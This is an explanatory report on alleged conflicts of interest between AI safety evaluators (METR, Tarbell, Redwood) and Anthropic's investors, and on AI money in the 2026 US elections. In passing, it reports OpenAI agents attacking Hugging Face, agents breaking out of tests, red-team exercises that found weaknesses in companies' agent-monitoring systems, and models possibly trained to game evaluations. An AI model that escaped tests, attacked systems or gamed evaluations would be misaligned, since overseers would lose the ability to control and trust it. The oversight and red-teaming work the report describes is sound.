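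The first argument against the subpoenas is that some donors will stop giving to unpopular causes if a powerful company or a hostile official can learn their names. American courts have long taken this concern seriously. In 1958 the Supreme Court stopped Alabama from obtaining the membership list of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People, whose members faced violence and the loss of their jobs. In 2021 it struck down a California rule that made charities give the state the names of their major donors. A federal appeals court has protected a political campaign's internal messages from its opponents in a lawsuit. These protections have limits, but a court would usually want a demand to be narrow and serve a real need.

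OpenAI's requests about Musk came fairly close to that standard, but its demands for all funders and all documents on SB 53 did not. Those demands would also have given the answers, along with the names of people who had talked to the groups, to the company the groups were criticising. A disclosure law could avoid much of this by requiring only groups that sponsor bills to name donors who supply more than, say, a tenth of their budget, and by making the answers public.

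OpenAI had also complained to California's Fair Political Practices Commission in July 2025 that the Coalition for AI Nonprofit Integrity had broken lobbying laws and had hidden ties to Musk, according to Newsmax's *OpenAI Accuses Nonprofit of Violating Lobbying Laws, Ties to Musk* (2025). A regulator like this can examine a group's records without giving the group's private correspondence to the company that complained.

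## METR, the Tarbell Center and the charges of September 2026

OpenAI never publicly showed that a rival was paying its critics. In September 2026 the Substack writer Kevin Bass tried to show something similar about Anthropic. His main target was METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models and reviews companies' safety claims. Bass wrote that METR was "on Anthropic's payroll".

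He was responding to Dario Amodei, who had just proposed that AI companies host "embedded evaluators" with almost the same access as employees, to check safety practices and report incidents. Bass's post had nearly 5 million views within a day (Wise, 2026, *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*). The New York Post followed the next day with *Meet Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s handpicked super-woke globalists* (Barrabi, 2026), which traced METR's roots to leading figures in effective altruism.

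Anthropic went ahead anyway, and its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work inside the company. The six-person team has company equipment and desks, and Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings from what it publishes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). If other companies or governments copy the arrangement, METR will be an obvious candidate for the work, and any bias in its judgement would then matter well beyond Anthropic.

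### From the share price to the evaluator

Bass's argument is better than his remark about the payroll, because it doesn't depend on anyone giving an order. He says Good Ventures holds Moskovitz and Tuna's Anthropic shares, which make up most of its portfolio. Good Ventures funds METR and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, which supports reporters who cover AI. Bass argues that both groups therefore get richer as Anthropic grows and would be crippled if it failed. In his account, Tarbell's articles make people afraid of AI, and that fear creates a demand for evaluators, which METR meets. People at either group who understood this would avoid hurting Anthropic without being told to.

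| Step in the argument | What is known |
| --- | --- |
| Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares | Probably true |
| The shares are most of its portfolio | Possible |
| Good Ventures funds METR | METR's list of donors does not include it |
| Good Ventures funds Tarbell | Coefficient Giving, which directs its money, supplied most of Tarbell's funding as of 2025 |
| Both groups would be crippled if Anthropic failed | Unlikely |
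| Neither can judge Anthropic independently | METR's published reviews offer a partial test |

Moskovitz has nearly confirmed the first step. Wise quotes him as saying that the shares are "entirely in our foundation", which most naturally means Good Ventures. Alexander Berger wrote that the shares did not literally go to Coefficient Giving, but that is compatible with Moskovitz's statement because Good Ventures is a separate body.

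The second step depends on how Good Ventures' latest available tax return valued its Anthropic shares. The return shows $10.1 billion in assets and groups private investments into general categories, without naming Anthropic. If that total counted the Anthropic shares at $500 million, the foundation had $9.6 billion in other assets, and a stake worth $7.7 billion would be about 45% of the new total. If it counted them at close to $7.7 billion, they were about 76% of the foundation's assets.

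### METR's donors

The third step is the weakest. METR names about 20 donors and donation channels, and neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving is among them. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding scheme run from the conference organisation TED. The list also includes the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences, employees of the trading firm Jane Street, and Britain's AI Security Institute. METR also earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office.

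This doesn't completely rule out money from Moskovitz and Tuna. METR thanks "many others" without naming them, and it takes grants from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, which combine money from different donors. But Bass called Good Ventures the "overwhelming funder" of the whole network, and a funder that large should appear on the list.

Bass would have had a better case if he had looked at METR's other donors, several of whom have, or once had, a connection to Anthropic shares. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended grants to METR, and Jaan Tallinn, who finances that fund, led Anthropic's first big investment round. Schmidt Sciences is another donor, and Eric Schmidt, who set it up with his wife Wendy, invested in the same round. Jane Street bought some of the Anthropic shares that FTX's bankruptcy estate sold in 2024, although METR's Jane Street donors are individuals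 and may own none themselves.

METR's list gives no amounts, so it is impossible to say how much of the budget comes from these people. METR's *Updates* records about $71 million in new commitments over the six months to August 2026. Wise doubled this to get an annual figure of $142 million, but a commitment can cover several years, and there is no reason to expect as much in new commitments over the next six months.

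How much a fall in Anthropic's shares would hurt METR depends on how much of its budget comes from Anthropic's investors and how much of their wealth is in the company. Suppose the shares lose half their value and every donor cuts all its giving in proportion to its loss of wealth. If Good Ventures supplied METR's whole budget and had 76% of its assets in Anthropic, METR would lose 38% of its budget. If Anthropic's investors supplied a third of the budget and had a third of their wealth in the company, METR would lose about 6%. The second pair of figures is invented, but it fits the donor list better than the first. Pew, Packard and the British government could still fund METR if Anthropic went bankrupt.

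There are also personal ties that don't involve shares. METR began as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Ajeya Cotra, now on METR's technical staff, used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, came from OpenAI, so the ties are not all to one company.

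### Free models and other favours

METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies, but it does accept free use of their models. Companies charge by the token, a small piece of text, and METR needs a great many tokens for its tests and research. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have all provided free access. This gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the industry, but no particular reason to prefer Anthropic.

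METR has tightened its rule on gifts from AI company staff. In 2025 Barnes wrote on the EA Forum, as elizabethbarnes, that METR was open to donations from employees of AI companies as long as they were not senior decision-makers and gave less than half of its funding. She listed this among the ways METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". METR now refuses any donation that employees of the leading AI companies make or direct. The change will matter a good deal from spring 2027, when many of Anthropic's staff can start giving their shares away. It is unclear whether the rule covers gifts from employees to a pooled fund that then independently decides to pass some of the money to METR.

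Anthropic's own standard for independence is that evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, or depend on it financially or operationally. METR seems to meet the financial part. But the standard doesn't cover the holdings of an evaluator's donors, which are Bass's main complaint.

Operational independence is harder, because METR's best work now requires confidential documents, internal tools and a desk in Anthropic's office. No law requires Anthropic to provide them, and it might not invite back an evaluator that embarrassed it badly enough. This puts more direct pressure on METR than a share price that affects some of its donors. The same pressure applies with every company that gives METR access, so it would tend to make METR gentle with all of them.

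METR also has an intellectual stake in Anthropic's methods. In September 2023 it published an outline of responsible scaling policies, and Anthropic had adopted the first such policy that month. When METR reviews Anthropic's risk reports, it is partly judging how well its own idea works. An evaluator might go easy on a system it helped design, or be unusually quick to notice when a company implements it badly.

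A week after Bass's post, Foundation for Freedom Online, a group that campaigns against online censorship, made a similar charge. *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) described a loop of evaluators, subsidised journalists and donors who invest in the companies. It also objected to METR's work with RAND, which gets more than half of its money from the US government. That complaint is hard to reconcile with Bass's, since federal money would make RAND less dependent on Anthropic. The loop does contain one real conflict of interest, though. A law requiring outside evaluators would make METR more important and probably easier to fund, regardless of which company's shares went up.

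### The Tarbell Center

Bass has a stronger case about Tarbell. According to Wise, Coefficient Giving's grant records show two direct awards to Tarbell totaling $3.7 million, and Tarbell acknowledges that Coefficient supplied most of its funding as of 2025. If Good Ventures holds the Anthropic shares, only a few steps connect those shares to the reporters.

But this shows only that Tarbell depends on Coefficient, and Bass needs to show that it depends on Anthropic. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion in 2025, so $3.7 million is less than 0.4% of a single year's giving. Moskovitz and Tuna could easily keep funding Tarbell even if their Anthropic shares became worthless. Tarbell would be in trouble only if they lost interest in AI journalism, and Anthropic's collapse might increase their interest because it would be major news.

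Tarbell says it does not let donors control its reporting, which is a standard policy at nonprofit newsrooms. Its articles have further protection from donor influence when they appear in outlets such as TIME, Science and the Los Angeles Times, because editors with no grant from Coefficient must find them worth publishing. Bass, however, counts publication in these outlets as a sign of the network's reach.

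But a firewall, like RAND's guidelines, has little effect on the choice of subjects. A reporter who thinks AI is mostly a marketing exercise may be less likely to apply to a programme whose main backer fears catastrophe, so the grants have probably increased the amount of coverage that presents AI as dangerous. To show that the grants favour Anthropic, someone would have to compare how Tarbell's reporters treat Anthropic and OpenAI with how other reporters at the same publications do. The articles carry bylines, so this would not be difficult.

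*Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner on 17 September, charged that "allies" of the company backed organisations that warn about AI. "Allies" can mean shareholders, former colleagues or people who merely agree with Amodei about the danger. It would be more useful to tell readers of Tarbell-supported articles that Tarbell's largest funder works mainly with the money of a couple whose foundation owns Anthropic shares.

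### Redwood Research and OpenAI's runaway agents

Redwood Research fits Bass's description better than METR does. Coefficient helped it get started and gave it $36 million in November 2025. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Berger told Smith that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support", since government institutes have struggled to keep their staff.

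Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, used Redwood to illustrate The Next Web's warning about scrutiny that depends on AI valuations. Berger had discussed an estimate of $370 billion in new charitable assets if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. Spending a tenth of that each year would come to nearly $40 billion, about 20 times what Coefficient expects to direct in 2026. The worry is reasonable for the future, but Redwood received its $36 million a year before Anthropic's shares began trading, from a funder whose money still came mostly from a Facebook fortune.

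A year after OpenAI demanded the names of Encode's donors because it suspected a rival was behind them, it invited Redwood, whose main funder is tied to Anthropic, to study one of the worst incidents in OpenAI's history. OpenAI's lawyers could have found that connection in a few minutes. If Redwood did serve Anthropic's shareholders, it would have had a reason to make OpenAI look as bad as possible, but OpenAI evidently did not expect that. Not many people know how to do this work, so OpenAI may have had few alternatives, but it could have avoided Redwood if it thought the group was working for Anthropic.

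OpenAI then gave outsiders access again. On 22 October METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its own agents, and had found a number of new weaknesses. In March a METR employee had spent three weeks on a similar exercise at Anthropic and had also found several. These summaries are too brief to show which company did worse, but they show that METR gave both rivals the same kind of test and published unflattering results about each.

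### What METR has concluded about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes risk reports on its own models. In its August 2026 report, which covered models up to 15 July, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". A misaligned model pursues aims its developers did not intend. METR published a review of the part of the report on misalignment on 20 October, a month before Anthropic's shares began trading.

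In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought Anthropic was probably right that the risk was low. Their main reason was that the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and they gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would have assumed.

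The review was close to the opposite of what Bass's theory predicts. He argues that METR gains when AI seems frightening and Anthropic seems trustworthy. The review described Anthropic's models as too limited to be very dangerous and the company as unable to properly demonstrate that they were safe, which is not what a shareholder would want emphasized before a stock market listing.

The terms of the review make it less impressive. METR itself called it "relatively lightweight". The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have removed any passage or stopped publication. It did neither, and METR says it made only minor changes after seeing the company's comments. But a company with a veto can allow mild criticism and block severe criticism, and the public can't know whether Anthropic would have let a harsher review be published unchanged.

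A sceptic can also point out that Anthropic needed this verdict, and that legislators and investors will remember "low" after they have forgotten the reservations. An evaluator that wanted to protect a company without losing its own reputation might write the same review, criticising the methods severely but reaching a conclusion that suits the company. So the review is good evidence that METR does not automatically approve what companies tell it, but much weaker evidence of what METR would do if it thought Anthropic should withdraw a profitable model, because METR has not said that any of Anthropic's models should be withdrawn.

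METR went further on 5 November, after receiving better access. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) dealt with the danger that AI will speed up the development of more powerful AI. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This was a fairly serious disagreement, because a company is supposed to be able to recognise when its models have crossed its own threshold.

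The same day, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up research at the company. METR could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers move faster. That reason is plausible, and METR could disclose the cuts and describe the important ones. Still, readers have to trust METR's judgement about the missing evidence, which METR says had more than one plausible interpretation.

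ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026), apparently describing this assessment, reported that Anthropic was developing AI twice as quickly as a year earlier. The finding embarrassed Amodei, who had been asking the whole industry to slow down. But it may have pleased investors, since a company that is speeding up two weeks before its listing looks like a good investment. So although METR was clearly willing to contradict the chief executive's public image, the finding is poor evidence that METR was willing to hurt the share price.

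In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026), writing for herself and not for METR, says she thinks talk of auditing AI companies is premature. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Training may also have taught models to do well on the tests. When the methods are this unsettled, two honest experts can disagree about whether the same evidence shows that the risk is low. A slight preference for Anthropic could then affect an expert's answer without anyone noticing, including the expert.

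### How auditors and drug trials deal with the same problem

Other fields let interested parties pay their evaluators far more directly than METR does. Listed companies, for example, pay the accountants who audit them. This arrangement failed badly at Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. The year before, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had earned $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services, so a strict audit would have put the larger fee at risk too. Since 2002, US law has required a committee of independent directors to hire the auditor, banned auditors from selling most kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, and given a public board the power to inspect their work. Auditors also may not own shares in those companies.

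METR's finances look clean by that standard, and critics might have paid more attention to Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators. Accenture, a consulting firm, has had a partnership with Anthropic since December 2025 to help large companies adopt Claude. Because it makes money when customers buy Claude, its position is much closer to Arthur Andersen's than METR's is.

There is experimental evidence that payment affects what auditors report. In a trial published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan studied industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat. Plants there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit when the true ones were higher. For a random half of the plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings.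 These auditors reported much more honestly, and the plants then cut their pollution.

METR already gets its money from someone other than the company it evaluates, but it lacks the other safeguards of the Gujarat system. In Gujarat, a second team sometimes repeated the measurement, and the plant could not pick its auditor, whereas Anthropic chose METR. A government could instead assign evaluators to companies from an approved list and have a second group with different donors examine some of the same confidential evidence. Redwood would not be an ideal second group because it shares much of METR's outlook and some of its people. Ryan Greenblatt, for example, moved from Redwood to METR.

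Drug companies usually pay for the trials of their own medicines, and this seems to affect the published results. A 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues for Cochrane, which assesses medical evidence, found that industry-funded studies reached favourable conclusions about a third more often than other studies. Regulators tolerate this funding because they have other protections. Companies have to list most trials in a public register, and the US Food and Drug Administration can analyse individual patient data itself instead of relying on the company's summary.

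AI evaluation has the opposite combination. METR takes no fee from the companies, but no regulator routinely sees the evidence that Anthropic removed from its November assessment, and the company did not have to announce an agreed test in advance. Giving a public body access to the unredacted material would raise confidence in METR's verdicts more than replacing every donor who owns Anthropic shares.

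### Did anyone stage Jacob Coxon's resignation?

Ben Goertzel claims that Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic was part of a planned media strategy. His argument starts from Coxon's past in the effective altruism community, which is on record. Coxon's contacts there would have made a campaign easy to organise, but they would also have helped the news spread without one.

The claim that someone planned the resignation or its publicity to influence the public is an inference, and it could mean two very different things. Coxon may have decided to leave and then asked friends for help with wording and journalists' names, as many people would before making a public protest. Or others may have proposed the resignation to him as a publicity stunt. Drafts, messages or an agreement with a publicist from before he resigned could show which happened, but neither Goertzel nor Bass has produced any.

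Goertzel's suspicion rests partly on how far the story spread, but the state of public opinion is a simpler explanation. Fortune (2026) compared Coxon's departure with earlier ones. When Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to warn about AI, ChatGPT was five months old and hardly anyone was protesting against data centres. When Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike left OpenAI a year later, much of the public saw a quarrel inside a company. By the time Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026, public opinion was turning. Coxon spoke to people who were already worried. The timing does not rule out a plan, since a clever campaigner would also have waited for such a moment, but Coxon did not need a secret network to get people's attention.

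The resignation also came within days of Amodei's call for embedded evaluators and slower development. Both men were reacting to the events of the same summer, which could explain the timing without a coordinated campaign. AI agents had broken out of tests and, as Cotra notes, both OpenAI and Anthropic had slowed some of their training to work on safety. A company about ten weeks from the largest share sale in history also had little to gain from arranging for one of its own researchers to quit in alarm.

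## Anthropic's money in the 2026 elections

In the 2026 elections, Anthropic itself gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI regulation. That is a direct tie, whereas the charge against METR rests on what its donors may own. The dispute is about who decided how to spend Anthropic's money and whether the company got anything in return.

### Public First Action and its super PACs

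Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah, founded the nonprofit Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. Under US law, this kind of nonprofit can campaign on issues without naming its donors. Public First Action works with three super PACs, which Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists as Jobs and Democracy PAC for Democrats, Defending Our Values PAC for Republicans and the bipartisan Public First PAC. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections, but it must name its donors and may not coordinate its spending with a candidate.

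Anthropic (2026) announced a gift of $20 million on 12 February. The company wanted transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at biological weapons and cyberattacks. It opposed overriding state laws unless Congress passed something stronger. It wrote that these policies were not for its own benefit, since they would bring "more scrutiny of companies like ours, not less". That fairly describes the transparency rules but is less convincing for chip controls, which would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

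On 21 July Anthropic (2026) announced another $20 million, bringing the total to $40 million, which is why both figures circulate. By then the company thought transparency was not enough, and wanted governments to be able to slow or block the release of a model that posed a serious risk of catastrophe. A company with a very profitable model has little commercial reason to ask for that. But in the same announcement Anthropic supported action against distillation, which would protect it from cheaper imitators.

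### Money that could not go to candidates

Many news outlets reported the February gift as election money. In April, Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* revealed that the company had barred its use to influence federal elections. Anthropic's July announcement extended this to state and local elections and applied it to both gifts. (The company has promised a similar bar on political use for its planned public benefit fund.)

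Neither Anthropic nor Public First Action mentioned the restriction until Transformer asked whether the gift complied with the law against political contributions by government contractors, and Anthropic then disclosed it. Anthropic had an agreement with the Pentagon in February, so the restriction may have had more to do with that law than with principle. The silence helped Public First Action, because politicians and other donors thought it had much more to spend on elections than it did. Bass considers Transformer, which the Tarbell Center publishes, part of Anthropic's network, yet it ran this embarrassing story.

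Even with the restriction, the money could still help candidates indirectly. A nonprofit like Public First Action generally has to keep election work below half of its spending, so every dollar Anthropic gave for public education let the group spend almost a dollar of other donors' money on elections. Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Public First Action had passed $15.4 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC by the end of September. To stay within the usual limit, the group had to spend more than $15.4 million on other work, and the February gift alone could have covered that spending.

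The restriction is Anthropic's only instruction on record. No public document gives the company a say over which candidates the super PACs support. But the group had an obvious reason to keep Anthropic happy between February and July, when it could hope for more money.

Public First Action was also less dependent on Anthropic than its opponents suggest. The group said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, of which Anthropic had given at most a quarter. Anthropic's July gift raised the company's share to no more than 40%. Losing Anthropic's money would have hurt the group badly, but the group would have survived.

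### Who else gave

Public First Action lists "Accountability and Transparency" as its top AI issue but does not name its donors, so the source of most of the other $60 million is unknown. Carson said that employees of OpenAI, Google, DeepMind and X had contributed, according to an article on the website of Rep. Ted Lieu's office. In the spring, Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million had reached the super PACs from anonymous donors other than Anthropic.

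The super PACs' filings name some donors. According to Transformer's *Anthropic*, the company's employees gave $3.15 million to Public First PAC, including $1 million from Dario Amodei. Citation Needed's *Public First* reports that four employees gave a combined $2.15 million between 8 and 11 June, about two weeks before the New York primary in which the network spent most heavily. Four such large donations in the same week are unlikely to be a coincidence, so somebody probably asked for them, perhaps a colleague, a friend or Public First itself. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* found public threads urging people to give to candidates whom Anthropic's staff also supported, which shows that appeals could spread without the company's help.

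Coefficient Giving, Good Ventures, Moskovitz, Tuna and Tallinn do not appear among the leading donors to the super PACs. Charities may not pay for campaigns for or against candidates, but individuals can do so with their own money, and any of these three people could have given to Public First Action anonymously.

The named donors include people from the AI safety community. Michael Cohen, an AI policy researcher at Berkeley, gave $500,000 and told Transformer that he wanted to counteract the industry's spending. Steven Adler, the former OpenAI researcher who had told Nolan how dangerous many researchers consider Anthropic, gave $10,000 to Jobs and Democracy PAC. It would be strange for Anthropic to direct a donor like that, and shared aims explain his gift much better. But shared aims can't explain gifts from anonymous donors.

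### AnthroPAC

Anthropic also has its own political committee, AnthroPAC. Federal law bars companies from giving to candidates for Congress, but lets them set up a committee that collects voluntary donations from employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reported that AnthroPAC registered on 3 April, that each employee can give it at most $5,000 a year, and that it would support both parties.

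Anthropic's PAC is small. Transformer's *AnthroPAC* shows that it had raised about $404,000 by mid-October and given $198,250 to 81 candidates, 43 of them Republicans and 38 Democrats. It also gave $15,000 to each party's campaign committee in each chamber. Large companies usually buy goodwill in Washington by splitting their money about evenly between the parties, which a donor with strong views about who should win would not do.

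Employees were more selective in their personal donations, giving $263,000 directly to Alex Bores, the main author of New York's RAISE Act, and $202,000 to Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53. Anthropic's leaders don't all give to the same side, though. *Anthropic's Billionaire Co-Founder Completes Conservative Rebrand* (Shultz, 2026) described the co-founder Tom Brown as a new donor to Republican causes.

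### Leading the Future

The opposing network, Leading the Future, is older and richer. It launched in August 2025 with $100 million behind it, and Fortune (2025) reported at the time that it would follow David Sacks's approach to regulation, so it sided with the White House before the quarrel with Anthropic became public. It wants one federal framework that overrides stricter state laws. It has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and a nonprofit, Build American AI, that runs issue campaigns and does not disclose its donors.

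| | Public First | Leading the Future |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Position on state AI laws | Keep them unless Congress passes stronger safeguards | Override them with one federal framework |
| Largest known donors | Anthropic, $40 million, not for elections | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; Greg and Anna Brockman, $25 million together |
| Anonymous money | Pays for much of the super PACs' work | Pays mainly for issue campaigns |
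| Spending on races | At least $23.3 million on 14 candidates | $37.3 million on 50 candidates |

The super PAC network Leading the Future has raised $80.8 million, according to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*. Andreessen and Horowitz gave 62% of that, and the Brockmans gave 31%. People often call the network OpenAI's super PAC because Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, but this is only partly right, since the Brockmans gave in a personal capacity and OpenAI says it is staying out of the midterms. Anthropic, in contrast, gave a large sum as a company, but that money could not go to elections. Its chief executive gave a much smaller amount that could be used for them.

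Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) treats both networks as parts of a single effort by a few rich companies and investors to shape the rules that will govern them. It counts more than $180 million in gifts from them ahead of the midterms. Treating the networks together helps correct the idea that one side represents the public, since neither gets its money from many small donors. But the total includes money that Anthropic had barred from use in elections, and the networks were pushing for opposite laws.

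### The fight over Alex Bores

In October 2025 Bores, a New York state assemblyman and former Palantir employee, entered the Democratic primary for the 12th Congressional District in Manhattan. His RAISE Act requires AI companies to publish information about their safeguards and report safety incidents. Leading the Future made him its main target. In an early advertisement, the group warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules" (quoted in Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress*, 2026).

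Bores's opponents had already spent $1.1 million when Jobs and Democracy PAC joined the race in February with $450,000, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026). Jobs and Democracy eventually spent $15 million for Bores, while Think Big spent $8.2 million against him. His supporters also included You Can Push Back, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency investor Chris Larsen launched, and DREAM NYC, which received $790,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic researcher. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) put the total spent for Bores at $19 million.

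Each side used the other's donors against it. Leading the Future had already called the Public First network "Sam Bankman-Fried 2.0", with "the same people" and "the same funding", according to Quartz. News Times (2026) reported that the group's advertisements then told voters that Bankman-Fried's super PAC had spent $100,000 to support Bores in 2022. The super PAC did spend that money, but the claim about "the same funding" was false, because Bankman-Fried's giving had ended when FTX collapsed.

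Bores replied that "Trump mega-donors" were attacking him because they were terrified of him, which was a good message for a Democratic primary in Manhattan. The advertisements supporting him emphasized that he was a computer engineer who had written a law to hold big technology companies accountable, but gave less information about how much of their funding came from people who worked at a big technology company.

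Donors did not split strictly by employer. News Times also reported that an Anthropic employee and an OpenAI employee were the main backers of one pro-Bores super PAC, apparently DREAM NYC. A government accountability group worried that DREAM NYC was too close to Bores's campaign and might be illegally coordinating with it. Such coordination would be a serious breach of election law, but it would be between a candidate and his supporters, and Anthropic would not have needed to know about it.

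Bores lost on 23 June to Micah Lasher, another state assemblyman, who won 39% of the vote. Lasher told his supporters that he would not be "taking my cues" from either company. But Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) notes that he had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and wanted a moratorium on building data centres. Leading the Future had spent $8.2 million to keep Bores, another supporter of that law, out of Congress.

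The money's effect on the race is hard to determine. Encode's Nathan Calvin told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him, and that the backlash brought him within a few thousand votes of winning. Calvin campaigns for the kind of law Bores wrote, and his explanation omits the $19 million that other groups spent supporting Bores. Lasher was the favourite, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg contributed $10 million to support him.

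The race shows that people close to Anthropic will spend heavily to reward a legislator who writes the sort of law the company supports, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic can buy a seat. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that both networks were partly sending a message to other politicians. A legislator considering a similar bill now knows, whatever she thinks of Anthropic, that one network may attack her and the other may defend her.

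### Does Anthropic "own the Senate"?

The accusation soon spread from one House race to Congress. On 19 September, Earle (2026) reported in *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress* that some lawmakers saw the company's safety campaign as a disguised attempt to shut out competitors. The article also called Public First Action a super PAC, which made the $40 million look like election money. In November, tallies of lawmakers with ties to Anthropic went viral, and Becker (2026) linked the company's political money to chip export policy in *Does Anthropic ‘Own the Senate’?*

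How many lawmakers such a tally finds depends on what it counts as a tie. The public filings support very different numbers.

| What counts as a tie | Recipients | Total | Who chose them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A donation from AnthroPAC | 81 candidates, including 29 senators | $198,250 | Anthropic's committee |
| Personal donations from Anthropic's employees | 7 campaigns that Transformer lists | About $780,000 | Each employee |
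| Spending by Public First's super PACs | 14 candidates | At least $23.3 million | The super PACs |

AnthroPAC gave 29 senators a total of $87,000, an average of $3,000 each. No other list includes enough senators to make "own the Senate" sound plausible. Jobs and Democracy PAC spent about 76 times as much on Bores alone as AnthroPAC gave to all 81 of its candidates combined.

A donation goes into the candidate's campaign account. The law limits its size, and the candidate decides how to spend it and can return it. Independent spending has no limit, but the candidate can't control or refuse it. A senator can therefore appear on a list of politicians a donor has supported because a group she has never spoken to bought an advertisement praising her. Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska has had both kinds of support. AnthroPAC gave him $2,000, while Defending Our Values PAC had spent roughly $250,000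 supporting him by April, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Senator Jim Banks received $2,500 from AnthroPAC, but he had introduced his chip bill, the GAIN AI Act, eight months before AnthroPAC existed. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who received $3,500, was already planning AI licences in 2023, when Anthropic's Jack Clark opposed them. Both men probably got the money because of positions they already held or committees they sat on. A donation can still help a donor get a meeting, and a senator who hears from Anthropic more often than from its critics may come to see chip controls as Anthropic does. Establishing that would require records of meetings and drafts as well as donations.

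The tallies can also miss spending. Public First Action ran an advertisement telling New Jersey voters to call Representative Josh Gottheimer and urge him to support AI safeguards. According to NOTUS, a nonprofit can praise or criticise a candidate like this without itemising the cost in election filings, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for". Anthropic's $40 million could legally pay for such advertisements, which would be better evidence of the company's influence on Congress than AnthroPAC's cheques.

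### What the money had achieved by December

Neither network did well in November. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Two super PACs in Leading the Future's network spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to a Democrat who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Public First called the results a "crushing blow" to the industry's campaign against regulation, but in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost.

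Some of Leading the Future's candidates won, but so many of them were in safe seats that their wins are weak evidence of its influence. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge 2026) found in late October that only 5% of the AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Sam Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future also failed to scare politicians away from AI regulation. Doug Fiefia, a Republican whom the White House had pressed to drop an AI transparency bill, criticised AI super PACs during his campaign and won his June primary for the Utah state Senate. This is good news for Public First, but voters seem to have formed their views on their own, so the group can't take much credit.

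Anthropic had said in July that it wanted to make AI policy a more prominent issue, and AI did become one. But much of the anger was about data centres, which voters opposed in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Anthropic needs data centres as much as its rivals do, so if its money helped turn voters' attention to AI, some of the result was bad for its business.

Anthropic had not obtained a federal law by December, and the newly elected Congress does not meet until January. The company will not rely on Public First Action alone to influence that Congress. In the first quarter of 2026 it spent $1.56 million on its own lobbying, more than four times as much as a year earlier and about 50% more than OpenAI.

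## Critics who say the money makes safety groups too soft on AI companies

Kevin Bass and David Sacks think the safety groups push too hard for regulation and that Anthropic profits from it. People who want AI slowed or stopped cite the same shares, grants and friendships to argue that the groups ask for too little, because stronger demands would hurt companies their donors own shares in and their friends work for.

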